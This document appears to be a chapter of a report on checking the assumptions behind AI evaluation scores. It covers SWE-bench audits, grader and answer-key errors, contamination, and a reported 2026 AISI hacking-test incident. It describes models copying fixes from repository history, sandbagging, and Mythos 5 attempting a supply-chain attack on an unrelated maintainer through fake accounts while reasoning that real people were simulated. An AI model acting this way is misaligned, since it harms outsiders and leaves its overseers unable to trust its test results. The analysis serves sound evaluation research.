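To find the cause, the teams can exchange parts of their protocols. They start with the grading, because regrading doesn't require running the model again. If each team's grader gives the other team's patches nearly the same score as before, the graders aren't causing the gap. The teams then exchange instructions, tools and time limits, one at a time. If, for example, the second team's score falls from 71 to 63 when it adopts the first team's ten-minute limit instead of its own one-hour limit, the time limit explains most of the gap.

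In that case, one team measured what the model can do in ten minutes and the other measured what it can do in an hour, so neither made an error. Both teams can keep their scores if their claims mention the time. In the doctoral thesis *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), Tal asks when disagreement between instruments is a sign of error and when it means that they measure different quantities. Tal argues that the answer depends on the assumptions people use to model the instruments.

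National AI institutes have begun to make comparisons like this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has organised several joint tests. In one, led by Singapore, institutes tested the safeguards of two openly available models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Both a language model and people graded the responses. The strength of the safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of the model's grading. An evaluator who had checked that grader only in English and then used it in Telugu or Kiswahili would have been relying on a hidden assumption that it was as reliable in those languages. The participants also concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the human graders. A later exercise, on AI agents, focused more on problems with the testing methods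 than on the models' scores.

Joint tests are most informative when the teams' work overlaps. If each institute grades only its own language, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the languages or the graders.

### Rival explanations

Social scientists usually can't repeat an experiment under the same conditions in another laboratory, so they have put more effort into asking what else could explain a result. In the 1960s the psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley listed common ways in which an experiment in education can mislead, now called threats to validity. A class may score higher on a second test because the pupils have already taken the first, because the examiners have become more lenient, or because the weakest pupils have dropped out. If a school chose pupils for their extreme scores, their next scores will probably be closer to average whatever the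 teachers do.

Many of these threats apply to AI evaluations with little change. Suppose a developer updates a model, and its score rises from 60% to 70%. Before concluding that the model has improved, a reviewer can go through the list:

- Somebody may have changed the grader between the tests. The reviewer has the new grader score the old patches. If they now get 68%, the grader accounts for most of the gain.
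- Tasks that crashed may have dropped out of the second test. The reviewer compares only the tasks that finished both times.
- The developer may have tested many versions and reported the best. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60%, and each test has a standard error of 2 points, the best of them will score nearly 64% on average. A fresh test of the chosen version should remove this advantage.

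For each rival explanation, the reviewer needs an observation that would come out differently if that explanation were true. "The test might be biased" is too vague to suggest one, so lists of specific explanations are useful. But these lists only record mistakes people have already made. Campbell and Stanley's list also came from research on people, so they had no reason to include the possibility that a subject deletes the test.

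Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check to find assumptions without a ready-made list. A group writes down its current judgement and then every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the judgement to hold. For each premise, the members ask why they believe it, in what circumstances it would be false, and whether its failure would change the judgement. They then sort the premises by whether they are well supported, hold with reservations, or are little more than guesses. A related method, assumption-based planning, adds warning signs to watch for later.

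A CIA training guide illustrates the check with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Early in the case, many people assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The killers turned out to be two Black men in a blue car. The check could not have identified them, but it could have shown how little evidence there was for the van.

An evaluation team can do this in an afternoon, before running anything. In the software example, somebody would probably write "the model can't see the checks that will grade its patch", and somebody else might realise that nobody had confirmed this. The method works badly when everyone on the team shares a belief, because they will either rate it as well supported or never mention it. The team should therefore invite someone from outside, preferably a person who would face the consequences if the claim were wrong.

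### Experiments on the protocol

Discussion finds assumptions that somebody can put into words. An evaluator can find others by interfering with the test.

Regnault's results suggest changing whatever the protocol holds fixed. The evaluator lists every setting that stayed the same across attempts, such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the tools, the time limit and the software versions, and gives each an equally reasonable alternative. Ten settings with two options each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to run, but a random sample of 20 is enough for a first look. If the scores vary no more than they do in ordinary reruns, none of the ten settings is likely to have a large effect. If they vary more, the evaluator can compare the runs that used each option and retest the settings that seem to matter. Changing one setting at a time is simpler, but it can miss settings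 that matter only in combination, such as a longer time limit that helps only if the model also has a tool for running its code.

This method can't reveal the effect of something the evaluator never thought of as a setting. For example, many people used mercury thermometers without thinking of the glass as a setting.

It also helps to test systems whose results are known in advance. A program that submits an empty patch should fail every task. If it passes 20 of the 500, the grader is accepting empty patches on those tasks. The original programmers' fixes should pass, so if 30 of them fail, either the grader or the test environment is probably broken. A more demanding test is to remove the bug report from each task and run the model on what is left. If the model still succeeds often, it may be getting the answer from somewhere else, such as its training data or a stray file. These controls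 take little effort and catch gross errors, but they are little help in finding a patch that looks right, passes the checks and breaks something the checks don't cover.

To find subtler problems, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did during each attempt. Successes need reading as well as failures, because a success can be just as wrong. Suppose the model finds a stored solution in 2% of its successful attempts. A reader who picks 50 successes at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such case, and needs about 150 for a 95% chance. Reading only the transcripts that look odd may be quicker, but it won't show how common the problem is. Some problems also don't show up in transcripts. A model that remembers a solution from training may simply write it down, and the transcript will look like the work of a very good programmer.

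### Why the search is never complete

In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment measured how long particles called neutrinos took to travel from Geneva to a detector in central Italy. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Bokulich and Parker describe the team's careful uncertainty budget, which put random effects at 6.9 nanoseconds and systematic ones at 7.4. The combined uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, one sixth of the measured effect. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable, and a drifting clock also contributed. The budget did not include these faults because the team did not know about them.

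Most physicists had suspected something like this because the result contradicted relativity. AI evaluators have no theory nearly as firm that they could use to rule out a score as impossible.

An evaluator could prove that a list of assumptions is complete only by already knowing every condition that could affect the result, which is what the list is meant to find out. Checks also bring in their own assumptions, as De Luc's mixtures did. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one is false but not which. If the original programmers' fix fails the checks, the fault could be in the fix, the checks or the computer that ran them.

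Evaluators can still roughly estimate how many assumptions they have missed, using a method that software inspectors sometimes borrow from ecologists, who use it to count animals. Two reviewers search separately. Suppose one finds 12 assumptions, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's assumptions, so perhaps the second reviewer's 10 are also about half of the total, which would then be 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four. The estimate is probably too low, because reviewers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It is more useful when the two lists barely overlap, as a warning that many assumptions are still missing.

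The search can stop once no remaining effect is likely to change the conclusion. Bokulich and Parker give the example of a rain gauge used to check whether more than nine inches of rain fell in a month. If by far the largest source of error couldn't bring the total anywhere near nine inches, there is no need to estimate the smaller ones.

Disagreement between different methods can also suggest how much to allow for effects that nobody has identified. In the example of the two teams, the disagreement was about 6 points. Adding that to the budget for the software test would raise the combined standard error from 3.7 to about 7. The result would probably still support a claim that the model passes more than half of its attempts, since 70% is nearly three standard errors above 50%. It would not support a claim that the model beats a rival that scored 66%, unless the unknown effects were the same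 for both models.

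## Checking the test items and the grading

The first assumptions to check are that the grader scores answers correctly, that the items were new to the model, and that a pass means the model did the task as intended. All three have failed in SWE-bench, a well-known test of whether AI can fix real software, and they kept failing after experts reviewed its items.

### SWE-bench and its human-checked version

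SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, is built from problems that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. The model gets the description of a problem and the code as it stood before the change, and writes a patch. The patch has to pass two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it. The other passed both before and after, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.

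SWE-bench gets realistic tasks with little effort by reusing tests that software projects' own programmers had already written. But the programmers wrote each test to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some problem descriptions also left out necessary information, and some tests failed because of how the evaluator had set up the computer. These faults tend to lower scores. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), software engineering was a key part of how the company judged whether its models had reached a risk level for autonomy, so a score that was too low could make a model look safer than it was.

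OpenAI therefore had three programmers check each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, gives the total number of programmers as 93 in its write-up, also titled *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the remaining tasks still contained errors.

### What OpenAI's first audit found

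By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

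In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that wasn't in the description. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer happened to create, so a model that fixes the problem without creating a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked work beyond what was described. One task's description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original change repaired three, and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

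OpenAI's audit covered 138 of the coding benchmark's 500 tasks and found at least 59.4% of those 138 flawed, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* misread the 59.4% as a share of all the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI chose the 138 because a good model kept failing them, so one would expect to find tests that reject good work among them. Nobody in this audit reviewed the other 362, so 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, and 59.4% is almost certainly far too high.

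A flaw rate of 16.4% is still enough to explain the slowdown. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

However, some models passed tasks that they shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software introduced it, so the model had probably learned about the change in training.

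OpenAI then searched for contamination, meaning earlier exposure to the items or their answers. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code. GPT-5 could see the original fixes and might have given answers away, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks. The results are good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks before, but they don't show how much this raised any model's score.

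OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without saying which tasks it judged flawed. Other evaluators therefore can't remove those tasks and recalculate their scores.

### The replacement had similar faults

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-bench Pro from longer tasks. OpenAI searched it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. These results were a reason to worry less about memorisation, but not to trust the grading.

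The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the required behaviour. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another task used tests from when the project's own code was wrong. Those tests require the program to evaluate "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" as false, so a correct patch fails. An audit by one person and a model is modest evidence of how common such faults are overall, but a reader can confirm a case like this by reading the test.

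OpenAI did its own audit of Pro in July 2026, after the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and looking through the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

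Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two. Other tests were so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews.

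A model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed some broken tasks. It passed 587 of the 731 tasks, but if 249 are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of its passes were on broken tasks. With the agents' lower count of broken tasks, the minimum is still 56. Many of these passes could be due to weak tests, guesses, memorised fixes, or fixes the model found during the test.

The true flaw rate could also be higher than either review suggests, because neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. An evaluator can check this with little extra work by giving a random sample of those tasks the same review. If 4 out of 50 were broken, there would probably be about 36 broken tasks among the 445.

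### Auditing both passes and failures

OpenAI's first audit examined tasks that a model had failed, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 4,487 patches that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. A model looked for requirements that each patch might have missed and wrote a new test for every suspected fault. A failure counted only if the original fix passed the new test, the patch failed it, and a second model agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour.

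By this standard, 34.4% of the passes were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on Verified, 29.2% on Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's makers had written their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

These rates depend heavily on how one reads a task description. Yao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which reused each new test on other patches for the same task without reviewing every result. On three of the benchmarks it rejected 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 for the full method, and the full method confirmed only about half of those 1,863 rejections. They attribute the discrepancy mainly to vague task descriptions. Their corrections can only lower scores, because they never looked for good patches that the tests had rejected.

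An evaluator who wants to know what the score should have been needs a random sample of passes and another of failures. In the running software example, the model passed on 70% of its attempts. Suppose programmers recheck 100 passes and find that 10 are wrong, then recheck 100 failures and find that 20 were in fact correct. The corrected rate is

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.69.

The programmers would have lowered the score to 63% if they had checked only the passes, and raised it to 76% if they had checked only the failures. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the reported score is about right even though 13% of the individual grades are wrong. Those wrong grades would still matter to a manager who planned to install every patch that passed the tests, because one in ten of those patches is bad. The corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about five points, so 200 rechecks will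 reveal a large error in the score but not a small one.

Evaluators can also check the tests by running them on fixes known to be correct or broken. Testing the original fix would not have exposed the `get_annotation` problem, because that fix contains the function. A correct fix from a programmer who has never seen the original is a more useful control. To look for weak tests, the same programmer can take a working fix, break something the description clearly requires, and see whether any test fails.

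### When the reference answer is wrong

A grader can compare answers perfectly and still mark a correct one wrong if the reference answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in theoretical physics, most of which a leading expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest AI agent tested, initially seemed to have got several wrong. When the physicists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50.

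Errors in the answer key will cause correct answers to be marked wrong more often as models improve. Suppose 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a model's answers never match the wrong ones. If the model gets half the problems wrong, only about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets 2% of the problems wrong, about 71% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

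Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts examine 308 cases counted as errors on six physics benchmarks. The experts attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. A wrong answer key produces that kind of consistent failure, so a random sample of the model's failures would probably have contained a larger share of real mistakes.

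The corrected scores also need careful interpretation. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions. If the model had earned no credit on those 86, removing them would alone have raised the score to about 82%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to remove them. The comparison is better on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, because the reviewers kept 49 of them. They repaired 29, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

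### Programs and models as graders

Rule-based graders on two benchmarks caused 88 of the 95 grading errors that Ansari and colleagues found. One grader gave no credit for the answer *P*/(3√6) because the stored answer was written in the equivalent form √6*P*/18.

A language model can usually recognise that two such expressions are equal. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where a model did the grading, the experts blamed the grader for only 4 of 98 apparent errors. But all 98 were answers the grader had rejected, so the audit can't measure how often it accepts wrong ones.

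Chandra and colleagues assigned numerical values to the quantities in each problem, including some irrelevant ones, so that every answer was a number that was hard to guess. They did this to avoid using a model as the grader, which would have been another source of error. Numerical answers removed the difficulty of grading equivalent formulas, but they did not prevent ambiguous questions. After the final runs, the team found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and had to make the answer key accept the agents' different choices.

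Numbers don't show how a model got its result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to judge whether coding agents had passed legitimately. To check these judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases (87%), but the published agreement statistic implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. When they used three labels, they agreed on 31 cases, and the model judges gave the same label in all of them, though these were presumably the easier cases.

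Asking model reviewers a narrower question may be safer. In *TensorBench* (2026), two models checked all 1,393 runs for particular warning signs, such as empty patches or weakened tests, without having to solve the tasks themselves. The paper concluded that two agents' pass rates, 22.1% and 31.7%, were only loose upper limits on the share of tasks the agents had completed.

Before relying on a model as a grader, an evaluator can test it on answers whose correct grades people have already agreed on. The set should include correct answers in an unusual form and wrong answers that look polished. The evaluator should report separately how often the grader rejects the unusual correct answers and how often it accepts the polished wrong ones, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

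### Whether the model had seen the items

Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared items in two older coding tests by how closely they resembled models' training data. They found performance gaps of 32–62.5% between the most and least similar items. Some of the gap may arise because common kinds of problem are also easier, so it isn't a direct measure of memorisation. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI added a footnote to its own Pro score for GPT-5.5, warning that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

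The most convincing check is to use items that did not exist when the developer trained the model. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of 106 problems drawn from physics research, is designed for this. Its makers plan to keep adding dated problems from new papers and to record each version. A model may do worse on the new items only because they are harder. An evaluator can test for that by giving the old and new items to an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If the older model scores equally well on both, a drop for the newer model is much stronger evidence that it saw the old items in training.

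Evaluators can also alter published material. Many contributors to *TheoPhysEval* took a calculation from one of their own papers and changed it enough that nobody could work out the new answer from the old one. In one problem, they moved a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents still used the five-dimensional formulas and got the wrong answer. They would have seemed competent on the original problem, where those formulas are correct.

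Even private items may not be completely unseen. Some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule out a leak. They claim only that, as far as they know, none of the answers was public when they ran the test. One answer has since appeared in print.

The agents had clearly seen a lot of related physics. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, including some that depend on formulas from papers it could not look up. Whether this prior knowledge counts as contamination depends on the claim being tested. It is useful in an assistant for physicists, but it makes the result weak evidence that Astra could have derived those formulas itself.

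### Passes by an unintended route

A model that has never seen an answer may still find it during the test. Software projects keep a history of every change, and in many Pro tasks that history included the fix the model was supposed to write. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were copying fixes from the history.

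Luo and colleagues at Scale AI audited 3,810 passing runs on Pro and four other benchmarks. They compared models on Pro tasks that all the models in a comparison had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 had exploited some shortcut on 24% of these tasks, the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%, Fable 5.1 on 11%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on none.

These percentages do not measure how honest each model is, as Luo and colleagues point out. The evaluators did not give every model the same access to the history or the internet. A model that stops copying may also start failing, and failed tasks are left out of the calculation. The effect of leaving them out seems to be small. Of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had used a shortcut on 24, or 67%.

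A model that copies a fix might have been able to write it itself, so using a shortcut doesn't show that the model needed it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) estimates that access to the history raised the measured pass rates of affected models on Pro by up to 6.9%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 73%, because it measures something different and comes from a study with other models and another set-up. Reading the transcripts of passing runs shows how often a model took a shortcut. To find out how much of the score depended on it, the evaluator has to block the shortcut and run the test again.

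Epoch AI does this for Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off network access. But blocking a known route may not be enough. Luo and colleagues repaired one task so that the original shortcut no longer worked, but one of seven new attempts found a copy of the protected material elsewhere in the test environment. After they removed the copy, none of the next attempts reached the material, and one solved the task legitimately. They tried the full cycle of repair, new attempts and another audit on only three tasks, so there is little evidence yet about how well it works on a whole benchmark.

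### Patches that pass but nobody would accept

A project may reject a patch even if it passes every test without cheating. In a March 2026 study, four software maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Most of the patches had passed the automatic tests. Without being told who or what had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it.

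As a control, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers approved only 68% of these, so approval depends quite a lot on who is reviewing. To adjust for this, the researchers divided the approval rates for AI patches by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the control, the gap would have looked like about 35 points.

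The researchers note that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a programmer would normally revise a patch after a review, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. They do not claim that they found a limit on what the models can do or that the benchmark is useless for comparing them. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today. Reviewers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of their style, so only part of the gap comes from tests that were too weak.

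The reviewers also saw a few patches, covering 27 tasks, that had failed the automatic tests. They found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch, whereas OpenAI's audit found many tests that were too strict. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the 27 tasks were a small, non-random sample and OpenAI deliberately looked at the tasks that its model kept failing.

Some newer benchmarks try to grade patches on what maintainers care about. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, uses criteria for whether a project could accept the code, and a patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero. The top score at its launch in October was 45.5%. Like tests, these criteria can be too strict or too lenient. One way to check would be to have maintainers who didn't help write the criteria review an unlabelled mix of high-scoring,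 low-scoring and human-written patches.

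## Checking how the system behaves under test

Even if the grades are correct and the model has not seen the items before, a score only shows what the model did under the evaluator's conditions. Using the score to claim what the model can do, or what it will do elsewhere, requires three more assumptions: that the model showed its full ability, that it behaved as it would outside the test, and that the test was isolated from the rest of the world.

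### Drawing out what the model can do

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a system to show its ability. In the software test, clearer instructions stop the model from losing marks for submitting a patch in the wrong format. A tool that runs code lets the model see and correct its errors. More attempts help with bugs that the model fixes only sometimes. A larger computing budget, usually counted in tokens, lets the model reason for longer and take more steps before the evaluator's program stops it. Safeguards also affect the score, because a refusal scores zero, just like a failed attempt.

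Suppose the model passes 50% of attempts with a budget of one million tokens each, 60% with two million and 70% with four million. The 70% then mostly reflects the largest budget the evaluator tried. The score can't keep rising at this rate for long, because it can't exceed 100%, but doubling the budget again would probably raise it somewhat. It would be premature to claim that the model can't fix the remaining bugs.

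If the score stays at 70% with eight and sixteen million tokens, more tokens no longer help much in this set-up. The model may still lack a tool it needs, in which case adding the tool could make the score rise again. The grader may also be rejecting good patches on the remaining tasks, which a larger token budget would not fix.

A slow rise in scores can look like a plateau. If each score has an independent standard error of two points, a two-point gain is indistinguishable from chance. But if every doubling of the budget added two points, an attacker with a thousand times the budget would gain about 20 points.

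Some tests are too easy to show a model's limit. METR (2026), which tests new AI models, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not set the bound. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, so a reviewer would need to check those as well as the scores.

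### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging threatens any claim that relies on a low score, and a larger budget won't fix it. Deliberately wrong answers are harder to spot in a transcript than refusals because they can look like ordinary mistakes.

One crude check is whether a model scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below that. Unless the answer key is wrong or the grader is misreading the answers, the model must know a good deal to avoid the right option so often. A score of 25 is consistent with guessing, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't know the answers.

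An evaluator can also train the model briefly on correct solutions to some tasks and then test it on others. If its score jumps from 20% to 70% after a few dozen examples, the model probably had most of the ability already. It might have been holding back or misunderstood the task, but the first score was too low either way, so the reason doesn't matter for a claim that the model can't do the tasks. If the score doesn't change, the training may have been too weak.

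Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes this assumption in its safety argument, where it claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists the possibility that this claim is wrong as a limitation. Because the assumption is stated, a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind it, which is harder when an evaluator reports only a low score.

### The July 2026 incident

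People who test models' hacking ability have good reason to worry about underestimating it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, therefore used to give models open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switch off the developers' misuse filters. In July 2026 it ran seven models through a hacking challenge to find protected data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

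In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack: it tried to plant malicious code in software that the target might install. It submitted the code to a public project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

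AISI had opened the connection so that the models could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against people. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including keeping to its limits.

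AISI relied on general security monitoring to catch anything unexpected. The monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

Another false assumption was that models could always solve the challenge by permitted means. Some instructions prohibited using a network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake, the model tried to attack the forbidden route, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a report by the technology news site XenoSpectrum. A failure under those instructions would be weak evidence about hacking ability. But the mistake can't explain all of the misconduct, because AISI also saw misconduct in some runs with adequate instructions.

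The 122 runs were not independent attempts, so any statistics that treat them as independent rest on a false assumption. One agent used the open internet to post public messages offering to collaborate with others on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, from runs that also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

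Before the first run, someone could have tried to reach an outside computer from inside the test environment. This check would probably have exposed Anthropic's problem in minutes. AISI would have learned nothing new from it, because AISI already knew the connection was open and had misjudged what the models would do with it.

These failures changed a safety claim as well as the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Mythos 5.1, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the incidents made the company less certain.

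### Replaying the incident

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If that false belief caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

On long tasks, software often replaces a model's full history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removing wording that misleadingly described people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary while another model simulated the results of its actions. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer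 and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

A false belief about the maintainer is therefore a poor explanation for the attack. The explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the facts, which suggests that AISI's decision to leave out such an instruction mattered. The prohibition might work even better in the original instructions, where an evaluator would normally put it. But it failed in 12% of runs, so it can't replace closing the connection.

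The replays also show how much a model's answers depend on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in three models.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was in 2026, which was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finishing tasks encouraged it, but they say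 their evidence for this is indirect.

### A wider test in simulation

The team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would behave similarly. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, so the results apply to models that are already stuck and could be quite different for models starting afresh.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main stated reason for not doing so |
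|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier or it had better tools. Elicitation therefore matters for tests of conduct too, because a model can't misbehave in ways beyond its ability.

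The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low for a different reason. The model reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could handle before they were due to end. If all of those runs would otherwise have ended in an attack, the rate would have been about 85%. That is very unlikely, but there is some sign that the limit mattered. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%, whereas the other models reached these two stages at more similar rates. An evaluator can spot this problem by counting how many runs ended for each reason.

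Opus 5 was one of the models tested, and it also ran the simulations and classified the results. Models used as judges tend to favour their own output, so a reviewer should ask for people or a different model to recheck a sample of the transcripts.

### Finding out whether the model recognised the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, which makes the measured rate of misconduct too high. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the rate too low.

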